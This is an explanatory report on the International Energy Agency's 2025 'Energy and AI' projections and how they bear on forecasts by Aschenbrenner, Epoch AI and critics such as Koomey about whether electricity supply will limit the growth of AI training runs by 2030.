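# The IEA's "Energy and AI" report in the debate over whether electricity limits AI scaling

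## The 2024 forecasts: how much power would the largest training runs need?

*Energy and AI* (2025) is a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that compiles energy statistics and advises governments. Its central projection is that the world's data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. This figure covers everything data centres do, from video streaming to chatbots. It soon became part of a narrower debate about whether developers can find enough electricity to keep enlarging the computer clusters that train the most advanced AI models.

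In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast that the largest training cluster of 2030 would need about 100 gigawatts. In August 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI computing, forecast that the largest training run of 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts. Both forecasts came before the IEA report, whose launch IISD's *IEA report explores interdependencies between AI energy sector* dates to 10 April 2025.

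### Power, energy and the size of a training run

A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of electricity use or supply, and a large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of electricity. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant draw of one gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh a year. The IEA's 945 TWh therefore equals an average draw of about 108 GW across all the world's data centres.

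A data centre's capacity is the most power it can draw, and its load factor is its average draw divided by that capacity. *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?*, an explainer from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, illustrates the same distinction with a generator. A generator with a capacity of 1 megawatt (MW, a thousandth of a gigawatt) produces 1 megawatt-hour in an hour at full output and 0.5 at half output. According to Epoch AI, Dominion, the largest utility in Northern Virginia, finds that its data centres draw 60% of their capacity on average, and other experts put the figure at 40% to 50%. Multiplying a country's data centre capacity in gigawatts by 8.76 to get terawatt-hours a year will therefore overstate the data centres' electricity use, perhaps by a factor of two.

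A data center also needs more power than its chips alone. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.96 for the other server and networking equipment, and by a further 1.2 for cooling and power distribution, which gives about 1,700 watts per chip. Because chips differ, forecasters often count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity.

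Training is the single large computation that produces a model, and inference is the everyday use of the finished model. A training run ties up thousands of linked chips for weeks or months, while inference consists of many small jobs that operators can spread over many sites. A run's size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it performs. OpenAI's GPT-4 required roughly 2e25 FLOP, which is a 2 followed by 25 zeros.

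GPT-4's training run also shows how power in megawatts translates into energy in terawatt-hours. The IEA estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 25,000 chips and that the whole installation, including cooling, had a rated power of about 22 MW. Over about 14 weeks at a load factor of 84%, that comes to about 42.4 gigawatt-hours, or 0.04 TWh.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast: 100 GW by 2030

On 4 June 2024, Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, released *Situational Awareness*. It argued at book length that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above human level) was only a few years away. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the argument rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner's power forecast is in the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*.

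Aschenbrenner extrapolated from the growth in computation used to train leading models, which had been about half an order of magnitude a year, or a little over threefold. He put the GPT-4 cluster of 2022 at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, multiplied that number by ten every two years, and allowed 1 kilowatt (kW) for each H100-equivalent. The last column below comes from a separate table, which estimates the total demand of all AI data centres.

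| Year | H100-equivalents in the largest cluster | Cost of that cluster | Power of that cluster | All AI, as a share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 1–2% |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | 5% |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | 20% |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | 100% |

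Aschenbrenner's allowance of 1 kW is lower than the figure for an H100 from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, which estimated about 1.4 kW. He rounded down because he expected some improvement in efficiency, and he applied the same 1 kW to every year. This makes the early rows too low. His 10 MW for GPT-4's cluster is less than half of the IEA's later 22 MW. If chips keep improving, it also makes the last rows too high.

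The column for all AI is based on a slower trend, with investment doubling each year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to about $8 trillion in 2030. Aschenbrenner gives the power forecast as a share of US electricity output, which is about 4,250 TWh a year, or 485 GW on average. The forecast is therefore roughly 24 GW for 2026, 97 GW for 2028 and 485 GW for 2030, though he did not expect all of these data centres to be in the United States. He expected inference to take a strong majority of the chips. Even so, the largest cluster's share of the total climbs from about 4% in 2026 to about a fifth in 2030, because it grows faster than everything else.

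He called power "probably the single biggest constraint". There was little spare capacity, and long-term contracts had locked up much of what existed. A new nuclear plant takes a decade to build. US generation had grown by barely 5% in ten years, and utilities were forecasting only 4.7% more over the next five. He thought chip factories were a smaller problem, since AI chips took up less than 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, and could displace other products there. In the near term, though, he expected advanced packaging (the step that joins processor to memory) and high-bandwidth memory to limit chip output.

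He proposed meeting the power demand with American natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields, around Pennsylvania, were producing about 36 billion cubic feet a day. He estimated that this could run just under 150 GW of simple generators, or 250 GW of more efficient combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's waste heat to drive a second turbine. A 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells. One rig drills roughly three wells a month, so 40 rigs could drill them all in under a year, and the Marcellus had about 80 rigs operating as recently as 2019.

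His arithmetic is loose. At his own conversion rates and his figure of 0.01 billion cubic feet a day per well, 100 GW would take about 1,400 wells with combined-cycle plants or 2,400 with simple generators. Forty rigs would need 12 to 20 months to drill them. He also allowed one rig for replacing exhausted wells, but his figures imply at least seven. This doesn't overturn the conclusion, because the region has managed at least this much drilling before.

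Aschenbrenner acknowledged that turbines were the harder part. He estimated that 100 GW of gas plants would cost about $100 billion, at under $1,000 per kilowatt, and that builders could complete a combined-cycle plant in about two years. (According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the wait for the largest turbines had reached six years by 2026.) Aschenbrenner considered the remaining barriers "entirely self-made", and named permitting rules, utility regulation and the climate pledges of governments and technology companies.

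### Epoch AI's forecast: 6 GW for one run

Epoch AI published "Can AI scaling continue through 2030?" two months later. Epoch examined whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade, and estimated demand and supply separately.

The demand estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained for 72 days on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts each, those chips needed 27 MW. The run took about 4e25 FLOP. If training compute grew 4.1 times a year for six more years, the largest run of 2030 would be about 5,000 times bigger, or 2e29 FLOP.

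Power would have to rise about 200-fold, not 5,000-fold, for three reasons. The computation that AI chips perform per watt had grown about 28% a year since 2010, and at that rate would quadruple by 2030. Developers were moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. Training runs had also been getting 20% longer each year, so a run in 2030 might last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. Multiplying 27 MW by 200 gives between 5 and 6 GW, which Epoch AI gives as 6 GW.

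Unlike the other two factors, the factor of 3 for longer runs reduces power but not energy. A run that takes three times as long needs a third of the power, which makes it easier to find a site and a grid connection, but it uses the same amount of electricity. The saving in energy is therefore only eightfold, and the 2030 run would still use about 30 TWh, some 600 times as much as training Llama 3.1 405B.

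Six gigawatts is just over 1% of the 477 GW that the United States generated on average in 2023, but about 30% of the roughly 20 GW that all US data centres were drawing. The biggest single industrial users, aluminium smelters, take about 1 GW.

### How much power one developer could get

Epoch AI thought a single campus would likely have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030. At the low end, Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, though two utilities were contesting the deal. At the high end, Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a campus of up to 5 GW, called Stargate. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, had said that sites for 1 GW existed but that a site for 5 GW would be hard to find. A 5 GW campus would need over 300 days to complete a training run of 2e29 FLOP; in 100 days it could complete a run of about 7e28 FLOP.

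A developer could get round this limit by splitting the run among several sites, which would need to exchange results only once per batch of training data. Google had already trained its Gemini Ultra model across more than one data centre. Epoch AI calculated that even a fibre loop round the country would add only about a tenth of a second to each exchange, and that companies could lay enough fibre to carry the traffic. Aschenbrenner had left this question open, remarking in a footnote that power would be much easier to find if a cluster could occupy 100 locations.

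The amount available to such a network follows from a chain of estimates:

1. US data centres drew about 20 GW on average, which at typical load factors meant about 40 GW of capacity.
2. At 15% growth a year, capacity would reach about 90 GW by 2030.
3. Uses other than AI, growing at 8% a year, would take 60 GW of that and leave 30 GW for AI, ten times the AI capacity of late 2023.
4. The best-supplied company might hold a third of the AI capacity and devote 80% of its share to one training run.

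The result is about 8 GW, a third more than the 6 GW the run would need. With the uncertainties included, the range is 2 to 45 GW.

The range is so wide partly because AI gets the power that other uses leave over, so a small change in total growth has a large effect on AI's supply. With the other steps unchanged, 10% growth a year would leave about 3 GW for the largest run, and 20% would leave about 15 GW. The 15% figure came from forecasts at the time. Dominion was planning for 10% to 15%, a neighbouring utility expected 17%, and the bank Goldman Sachs projected 15%.

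Epoch AI used these forecasts of what the industry would build as a guide to what it could build, a choice Epoch AI described as arguably conservative. Cost alone would not prevent faster construction. Paying for new gas plants would add about 40% to the cost of the chips in 2030, and the United States had added an average of 25 GW of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010. But transmission lines took about ten years, and new power stations were waiting around five years for a grid connection. For these reasons, Epoch AI left out of its figures the kind of emergency construction programme that Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on.

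To compare power with the other possible limits, Epoch AI converted each into the largest training run it would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP (80% range) |
|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, sites across the US | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Latency, the delay as signals pass between chips, sets a minimum time for each batch and so limits how many batches fit in a run of a given length. That limit was well above the trend. Data was the least certain of the four constraints, since the stock of web text would run short in about five years, but images, video and machine-generated text might extend it. Chip factories could supply about 100 million H100-equivalents for training on the central estimate, enough for a run of 9e29 FLOP. The available power would allow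 a run of only about 2e29 FLOP.

The ranges for power and chips overlap so much that their order is based only on the central estimates. Epoch AI also judged power easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated and could add 100 GW if it planned three to five years ahead.

### Why the two figures for 2030 differ

Both forecasts describe a training run of about 2e29 FLOP. Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster is four orders of magnitude above GPT-4, which took about 2e25 FLOP, and Epoch AI reached the same figure starting from Llama 3.1 405B. But one forecast puts the power needed at about 17 times the other's estimate.

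A factor of five comes from the number of chips, since Aschenbrenner assumed 100 million H100-equivalents and Epoch AI almost 20 million. Aschenbrenner assumed that a run with 10,000 times the computation would need 10,000 times as many chips. Epoch AI assumed that each chip would do more computation, by using 8-bit numbers and running for longer. The forecasts also differ slightly in scope, because Aschenbrenner was sizing a cluster that would also be needed for experiments and failed runs, while Epoch AI was sizing a single run.

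The rest, a factor of a little over three, comes from the power per chip. Aschenbrenner's figure is 1 kW, and Epoch AI's is 0.3 kW (6 GW divided by 20 million chips). Epoch AI extended the efficiency trend of the previous 14 years, while Aschenbrenner expected the gains to tail off once chips were fully specialised for AI. He added that if there were an unexpected breakthrough in efficiency, developers would do more computing with the same power rather than use less electricity.

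The split into factors of five and three is approximate, because the 20 million chips and the 6 GW come from separate calculations with different run lengths. Dividing 1.7 kW by the fourfold efficiency gain gives about 0.43 kW per H100-equivalent, so 6 GW would power about 14 million of them. The forecasts then differ by a factor of seven in chip count and 2.4 in power per chip, so chip count is still the larger part of the disagreement.

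If it ran all year, Aschenbrenner's single cluster would use 876 TWh, nearly as much as the IEA later projected for all the world's data centres in 2030. A 6 GW cluster would use 53 TWh.

Epoch AI wrote too early to use that projection, but it consulted an older IEA estimate, of about 200 TWh for US data centres in 2022, when working out how much power those data centres were already drawing. The IEA later based its own estimate of the electricity used in training on Epoch AI's dataset of 283 large models.

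## The IEA report of April 2025: how it reached 945 TWh and what that implies for training

The IEA started from the servers that manufacturers expected to ship, estimated how much electricity each would use, and added up the results for all the world's data centres. Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI had both started from the size of a future training run and worked out the power it would need.

The IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, wrote in the report's foreword that governments and markets had often lacked the tools to understand how AI would affect the energy sector. The IEA built a new global model to fill this gap and sent drafts to outside reviewers, including employees of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

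### The IEA's earlier figures

In January 2024 the IEA estimated that data centres, cryptocurrencies and AI together used about 460 TWh in 2022, almost 2% of the world's electricity, according to the extract in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024). The IEA expected the total to reach just over 800 TWh in 2026, within a range of 620 to 1,050 TWh.

The IEA's later figure of 415 TWh for 2024 is lower than its 460 TWh for 2022 because it leaves out cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA now estimates separately, at about 125 TWh in 2023. The IEA was already using a narrower estimate by mid-2024, when Current±'s *Global electricity demand growth in 2024 to be highest in five years* reported that it put data centres at 1% to 1.3% of world demand in 2022. In October 2024, when it published that year's World Energy Outlook, the IEA gave the same share as 240 to 340 TWh, excluding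 mining and data networks. Subtracting 125 TWh from the original 460 TWh leaves 335 TWh, near the top of that range. The IEA's *What the data centre and AI boom could mean* (2024), a commentary published soon afterwards, called data centres' contribution to world demand growth modest and announced a special report on AI for the following year.

The change in definition explains only part of the difference. In the IEA's central projection in 2025, the Base Case, data centres' electricity use grows by about 15% a year, which would bring it to about 550 TWh in 2026. Cryptocurrency mining would have to use another 250 TWh, twice its 2023 level, for the total to match the earlier projection of 800 TWh. The IEA had evidently lowered its near-term outlook as well. Its US figures also fell. S&P Global (2024) reported the January 2024 estimates as 200 TWh in 2022 and almost 260 TWh in 2026, but in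 2025 the IEA put US data centres at 154 TWh in 2023 and 183 TWh in 2024.

### From server shipments to terawatt-hours

The IEA adapted a method that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had developed over two decades. The main input is a forecast of server shipments up to 2028 by the market research firm IDC. The IEA checked this against other industry data and continued the trend to 2030. It then used shipments and server lifetimes to calculate the number of servers in use. In the Base Case, that number grows by more than 60% between 2024 and 2030, and about a third of the growth comes from operators keeping servers longer.

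The next step is to estimate the average power draw of each server:

average draw = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

Idle power is what a server draws when it has no work to do, and utilisation is the share of its computing capacity in use. Suppose a server draws at most 1,000 watts and idles at 350, a typical ratio for modern equipment. At 50% utilisation, about the best average that the large cloud companies achieve on ordinary servers, it draws 675 watts. At 20%, it does 60% less work but draws 480 watts, only 29% less.

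Accelerated servers, which contain specialised chips such as those used for AI, run at around 90% utilisation and need much more power than other servers. A server with two such chips needs less than 2 kW, while one with eight can need more than 10 kW. In the Base Case, accelerated servers still make up less than a tenth of all servers in 2030, but their combined capacity grows almost fivefold.

The IEA then adds storage and networking equipment, and multiplies the result by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment. In 2024 the world's computing equipment used 295 TWh and the average PUE was 1.41, which gives about 415 TWh. The IEA projects that in 2030 the equipment will use 733 TWh and better cooling will have reduced the PUE to 1.29, which gives about 945 TWh. Without that improvement, the total would be about 90 TWh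 higher.

The IEA did this calculation separately for each region and each type of data centre. It divided the world's servers among regions mainly using IDC's market data, adjusted for how digitalised each economy is and how much revenue its data centres earn. It applied American estimates of server lifetimes, power and utilisation to the whole world. Even the 2024 figures are modelled rather than metered, because very few governments require data centres to report their electricity use.

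The 945 TWh figure estimates how much electricity the expected hardware would use, not the most that data centres could obtain. The calculation doesn't compare demand with the electricity available, or use the size of future training runs as an input. Power shortages affect the projected number of servers only to the extent that IDC included them in its shipment forecast.

### The Base Case and its three variants

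The main results also appear in the IEA's online summary, *Energy demand from AI*, which projects that data centres' share of world electricity will rise from 1.5% in 2024 to just under 3% in 2030. Data centres account for less than 10% of the growth in world demand over that period, since industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning all add more, but they account for nearly half of the growth in US demand. American data centres use 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 130%, and Chinese data centres use 175 TWh more, an increase of 170%. The two countries account for almost 80% of the global increase in data centres' electricity use.

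The IEA has no direct measure of how much data centre electricity goes to AI, so it uses accelerated servers as a proxy. These servers used 15% of data centre electricity in 2024, or about 62 TWh. At the Base Case growth rate of 30% a year, they would use about 300 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 34 GW before cooling. The proxy leaves out AI that runs on conventional servers and includes other scientific computing that runs on accelerated ones.

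The IEA modelled three alternatives to the Base Case and extended all four cases to 2035. It describes the 2035 figures as exploratory, since industry forecasts cover only the next three to five years.

| Case | Main assumptions | Use in 2030 | Average draw in 2030 | Use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Current regulation; server shipments as the industry expects | 945 TWh | 108 GW | about 1,200 TWh |
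| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption; ample chips; fewer local power constraints | 1,260 TWh | 144 GW | over 1,700 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for computing services as the Base Case; more efficient hardware, software and cooling | 790 TWh | 90 GW | about 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption; less investment; tighter power and equipment supply | 670 TWh | 76 GW | about 700 TWh |

In the Lift-Off Case, operators build where power is available and generate more of their own electricity, partly from natural gas, using the grid as a backup. In the Headwinds Case, companies struggle to make money from AI and cut their spending, while local bottlenecks delay construction.

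The Lift-Off Case combines strong demand for AI with easier access to power, and the Headwinds Case combines weak demand with harder access. Neither covers the situation in the scaling debate, where developers want far more computing than the grid can supply. The two cases differ by almost 600 TWh in 2030, but there is no way to tell how much of that difference comes from power constraints.

### A fifth of new capacity at risk of delay

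In a separate analysis, the IEA looked at where developers planned to build data centres, how congested the grids were there, and how long connections were taking. It concluded that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the capacity planned for construction by 2030.

The Base Case includes the capacity at risk of delay. Installed capacity rises from 97 GW in 2024 to 226 GW in 2030, and roughly 26 GW of that increase, about a fifth, is at risk. At the projected load factor of 48%, 26 GW would use about 110 TWh a year. If all of it were delayed past 2030, data centres would use about 835 TWh in 2030, still twice as much as in 2024.

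Delays arise because a developer can have a data centre running in two to three years, while a new transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight. The IEA lists typical grid connection waits of one to three years in the United States, up to seven in Northern Virginia and up to ten in the Netherlands. Dublin had paused new connections until 2030. Developers had also lengthened the queues by filing duplicate and speculative applications. Grid operators could remove these from the queues, but that would not add capacity to lines that were already full. New gas-fired plants had to wait several years for turbines, which could delay some of them beyond 2030.

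The IEA also found that the existing US electricity system could accommodate up to 70 GW of new data centres if they used less grid power during periods of stress, about 1% of the time. These periods would last three to five hours on average, and operators could cover them with batteries or on-site generators, or by postponing some computing. Nobody was yet doing this at the necessary scale, and postponing work is expensive when accelerated servers cost up to $30,000 per kilowatt of capacity.

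Training suits this approach better than most computing because developers can schedule it in advance and run it far from users. The 20% figure covers data centres of every kind, so it may overstate the risk for training clusters that can be built wherever there is spare power. But a campus of a gigawatt or more needs a much larger grid connection than an ordinary data centre, and few places can offer one.

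### What the IEA found about training

The IEA bases its estimates for training on past models. Training the largest model in the Epoch AI dataset drew up to about 154 MW and used about 310 GWh, which implies a run of about 100 days at the IEA's load factor of 84%. Epoch AI's 6 GW run for 2030 would draw about 40 times as much power, and Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster about 650 times as much.

Training all 283 large models in the dataset, which goes back to 2020, took a total of about 1.7 TWh, or 0.1% of the electricity data centres used over the period. The IEA knew the power and duration of only some of the training runs. It estimated the energy use of others from the amount of computation and assigned the average to the rest, so it offers the total only as an order of magnitude.

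The IEA's training total is probably far too low as a measure of all training. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that AI power is split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. A third of the electricity that accelerated servers used in 2024 would be about 20 TWh, more than ten times the IEA's total, which covers several years. The IEA counted only the runs behind known large models, which may explain much of the gap.

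The IEA puts the capacity of a large AI-focused data centre at 100 MW or more. The largest site under construction was about 2 GW and the largest announced was about 5 GW, which is also the upper end of Epoch AI's range for a single campus.

The IEA did not forecast the largest training run in 2030 or say how far frontier models can scale. It did call electricity supply "a crucial determinant of AI development". In its 2024 commentary, it had warned that the energy sector might slow AI's growth if generation and grid capacity were missing where developers most needed them. Both statements concern how fast and where AI grows, not how large a training run can be.

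### Comparing the Base Case with the 2024 forecasts

The 100 GW cluster that Aschenbrenner forecast in 2024 would use 876 TWh a year, or 93% of the Base Case total for 2030. In the Base Case, the world's data centres add only 530 TWh between 2024 and 2030, and the IEA expects all the data centres in the United States to have a combined capacity of about 100 GW. Even the Lift-Off Case has no room for such a cluster. Data centres draw an average of 144 GW in that case, so the cluster would leave 44 GW for all the others, less than the 47 GW that data centres drew in 2024.

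His forecast is therefore incompatible with all four cases. But the IEA worked from expected server shipments, so the mismatch is evidence that the industry wasn't planning to build that much by 2030, not that the United States couldn't power it.

Epoch AI's forecast for US data centres is close to the IEA's. The IEA projects that their electricity use will rise by 240 TWh, or 130%, which implies about 425 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 49 GW. Epoch AI's forecast gives about 400 TWh. Both have electricity use growing by 15% a year, as does Goldman Sachs. The IEA estimates US capacity at 42 GW in 2024 and 100 GW in 2030, and Epoch AI estimates 40 GW and 90 GW.

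Epoch AI judged a training run of 2e29 FLOP feasible with slightly less electricity than the IEA projects. Substituting the IEA's 100 GW for Epoch's 90 GW, and keeping Epoch's other assumptions, leaves 40 GW for AI and almost 11 GW for the largest training run, compared with the 6 GW that a 2e29 FLOP run needs. If grid constraints delayed a fifth of the new American capacity, and the whole shortfall came out of AI's share, the largest run could still get 7 to 8 GW.

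The agreement between the two figures is weaker support than it seems, because both rely on the industry's own expectations. Epoch AI used forecasts from utilities and a bank, and the IEA used forecasts of server sales. If the industry was too optimistic about its growth, both figures are too high. The IEA's figures also can't be used to check Epoch AI's assumptions about how much AI capacity one company could devote to a single run. But on those assumptions, the Base Case leaves enough electricity for a run of 2e29 FLOP, so it does not by itself show that power will stop training runs from growing before 2030.

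## Too high or too low? How the IEA figures were used and disputed

Opposing sides soon quoted the IEA report in arguments about the climate and the grid, as well as in the one about training runs. Axios (2025), in *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"*, led with the IEA's view that climate fears about AI "appear overstated". It then reported that local grids were already strained and could delay some projects.

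Amory Lovins, a physicist and veteran advocate of energy efficiency, cited the IEA's more reassuring figures in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025). These were its estimate that training every large AI model since 2020 had used on the order of 0.001% of the world's electricity, and its expectation that renewables would add 10 to 20 times as much supply as data centres would add demand. Lovins thought the bigger danger was an "electricity bubble", with hundreds of billions of dollars spent on power plants and grids for data centres that never arrive.

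Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body for the power industry, started from the same 2024 data and forecast that AI's power capacity could grow tenfold by 2030. An AI newsletter's summary, *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, stressed the strain on local grids, but misreported the IEA's percentage of world electricity as a percentage of all energy, a much larger total. *Information is Power* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, relied instead on US evidence. It cited a highest-level alert that the US grid reliability watchdog issued in May 2026 about the size and behaviour of data centre loads.

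Data centres cluster, so even a small share of world demand can overwhelm a particular grid. Lovins himself puts their share of electricity use at 1.5% worldwide, 4% to 5% in America and about a quarter in Virginia. The main dispute is over how much their demand will grow.

### Koomey's case against the forecasts

Jonathan Koomey's distrust of electricity forecasts goes back to the dot-com boom, when he was a scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In 1999 *Forbes* ran an article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills called "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". Claims circulated that the internet used 8% of US electricity and all computers 13%, and that computers would reach 50% within 10 to 20 years. Koomey and his colleagues counted the equipment and got 1% for the internet and 3% for all computers. According to Lovins, investors lost money on hundreds of power plants that the country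 did not need.

In an early 2025 interview, Latitude Media's *A skeptic's take on AI electricity load growth*, Koomey recalled that data centres' electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005, and that the industry responded by looking for savings. Between 2010 and 2018, data centres' computing output rose sixfold while their electricity use rose 6%. Chips improved, and companies moved their work from inefficient server rooms to the large cloud operators.

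*Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) is a guide published by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, in February, two months before the IEA report. It found no national surge in the data, as Americans used less electricity in 2023 than in 2022. The guide also compared past forecasts with actual generation for 14 utilities and grid operators that together supply about three-quarters of US electricity. The forecasts had usually been too high since 2009, but the 2023 forecasts still jumped, to 26% growth in ten years for the whole group and about 75% for Georgia Power.

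One reason for the overshoot is that a developer looking for a site asks several utilities about power and incentives at once. A utility that counts every enquiry will plan for data centres that someone else will supply or that nobody will build. London Economics International (2025), a consultancy, also blamed the developers' business model for over-forecasting.

The guide also estimated that data centres would account for at most 25% of the growth in US electricity use between 2020 and 2030. Lovins considers about the same share plausible, whereas the IEA's figure, by his reading, is 62% for 2023 to 2030. But the 25% comes from adding EPRI's highest data centre projection to a scenario in which Americans switch rapidly to electric cars and heating. If they switch more slowly, total electricity use will grow less, and data centres will account for a larger share of that growth.

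Koomey and colleagues treated as extremely high a projection that data centres would use about 8% of US electricity in 2030. That projection also looks outdated. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Berkeley Lab study, now gives a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. EPRI has raised its 2030 figures by 55% to 65%, according to Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026). Nvidia, which sells most AI chips and has reason to want data centres' electricity demand to look manageable, paid for the guide.

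Koomey's position had changed little by 2026. In March, Koomey's *New report out today* introduced a second guide, for regulators, which again warned of inflated and duplicate connection requests. Koomey's slides for an August talk in Ohio add a point about incentives: utilities earn money on new investment and fear blackouts more than they fear overcharging customers, while technology companies want capacity reserved in case they need it. The slides also quote the head of the power company Vistra, who thought connection queues might overstate what gets built by three to five times.

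In the same slides, Koomey judges the usual US forecasts "likely to be at the high end" of what could happen. He thinks that AI companies sell their services for much less than it costs to provide them, that good training data is running out, and that smaller models can do more of the work. He acknowledges that AI agents are pushing demand up. Most of these points concern whether scaling will remain worthwhile. If it doesn't, the forecast electricity demand won't appear, and something other than power will have limited the models.

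### What Koomey says about the IEA's own numbers

The IEA lists Koomey as an outside reviewer of both the 2025 report and its 2026 successor, Spencer and Singh's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*. That role does not imply endorsement, and Koomey has criticised the agency. In the Latitude Media interview, recorded before the 2025 report came out, he complained that outsiders could not reproduce IEA projections because the agency did not release its data or calculations. He also pointed out that the IEA had published two estimates for 2022 within one year, the first 50% higher than the second.

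The complaint about reproducibility is fair. The second is weaker, since only the earlier total included cryptocurrency mining.

In *Understanding AI Energy Use* (February 2026), Koomey and Masanet rely on the IEA's figures for data centres' share of world electricity and AI's share of data centre electricity. They call the agency's analysis of AI's effect on emissions a valuable thought experiment, and advise caution about every projection, including modest ones. Koomey does not say in any of these works that 945 TWh is too high.

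Koomey's criticism of utilities mostly doesn't apply to the IEA, which counted servers rather than connection requests and borrowed its method from the laboratory where he used to work. His objection that forecasters tend to adopt Nvidia's business plan as their growth forecast does apply, because the IEA's main input was a forecast of what manufacturers would sell. The comparison with the 1999 claims is also limited, because those claims were wrong about their own time by a factor of four before anyone extrapolated them, whereas Koomey accepts the IEA's starting point.

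### Have AI servers ended the flat period?

Koomey agrees that data centres are growing again. In his figures, they used about 2% of US electricity in 2020, 4.4% in 2023 and 4.7% in the latest count. Total US electricity use rose by just over 2% in both 2024 and 2025, after five years without growth. In *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, Koomey still describes this as local growth rather than a national explosion.

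Computing is now growing much faster than it did in the flat years. It rose sixfold over those eight years, or about 25% a year, and efficiency gains of about 24% a year absorbed nearly all of that growth. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), the August paper written with Epoch AI, puts the current gain in computation per watt at 40% a year for the leading AI chips. But the total computing capacity of installed Nvidia chips is growing 2.3-fold a year, so the power they need still rises by about 64% a year. To keep electricity use flat again, chip efficiency would have to more than double every year. The savings from moving computing to large cloud operators can't be repeated either, because AI already runs in their data centers.

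That leaves better algorithms and slower demand. Lovins writes that AI's technical efficiency roughly quadruples each year, which is believable because Epoch AI and EPRI cite a threefold annual gain from algorithms, and 3 times 1.4 is 4.2. So far, though, developers have used the gains to train better models, as Koomey and colleagues concede in their guide. When the Chinese company DeepSeek matched a leading Meta model with about a tenth of the training computation, the large American cloud companies announced more spending.

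Microsoft's chief executive explained this with the Jevons paradox, the idea that people use more of something when it becomes more efficient. Koomey thinks the idea is overused. In most of the economy, he says, extra use cancels only 10% to 20% of an efficiency gain, and AI suppliers are assuming that demand for their product is infinite. They therefore disagree about what customers will pay for AI, a question that can't be answered by engineering analysis.

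### Checking the forecasts against chips

A data centre without chips uses little electricity, so chip supply can be used to check utilities' forecasts. NASEO (2026), a presentation at a 2026 conference of US state energy officials, compares those forecasts with two other benchmarks, one of them a projection from chip shipments. Utilities together forecast about 90 GW of growth in data centre load by 2030, while the benchmarks give 60 to 65 GW. Canary Media reports that the consultancy Grid Strategies found utilities might be overstating data centre demand by as much as 40%, a figure that probably comes from the same comparison.

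The IEA's projection passes this test, because it shows US data centre capacity rising by 58 GW between 2024 and 2030, slightly less than the chip benchmark. Duplicate requests can explain why the utilities' figures are so high, but they are not a reason to lower the IEA's. However, the benchmark is not very independent of the IEA's projection, because both depend on expected hardware sales.

### Forecasts higher than the IEA's

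Few critics say outright that the IEA's figures are too low, but several have published numbers that imply it. The IEA has barely changed its own projection. Its 2026 summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, gives 950 TWh for 2030.

The most awkward comparison for the IEA is with Berkeley Lab, because both work from equipment shipments. Smith and colleagues at the lab expect US data centres alone to use 649 TWh in 2030, about two-thirds of the IEA's total for the world. The IEA's 2025 report implied about 425 TWh for the United States. Part of the difference arises because Berkeley Lab counts more small sites. For 2023, it estimated 176 TWh and the IEA 154 TWh, a gap of 14%. Raising the IEA's 2030 figure by the same proportion gives about 485 TWh, still more than 160 TWh below Berkeley Lab's projection. Adding Berkeley Lab's US figure to the IEA's 2025 projection for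 the rest of the world gives about 1,170 TWh, which is closer to the IEA's Lift-Off Case than to its Base Case.

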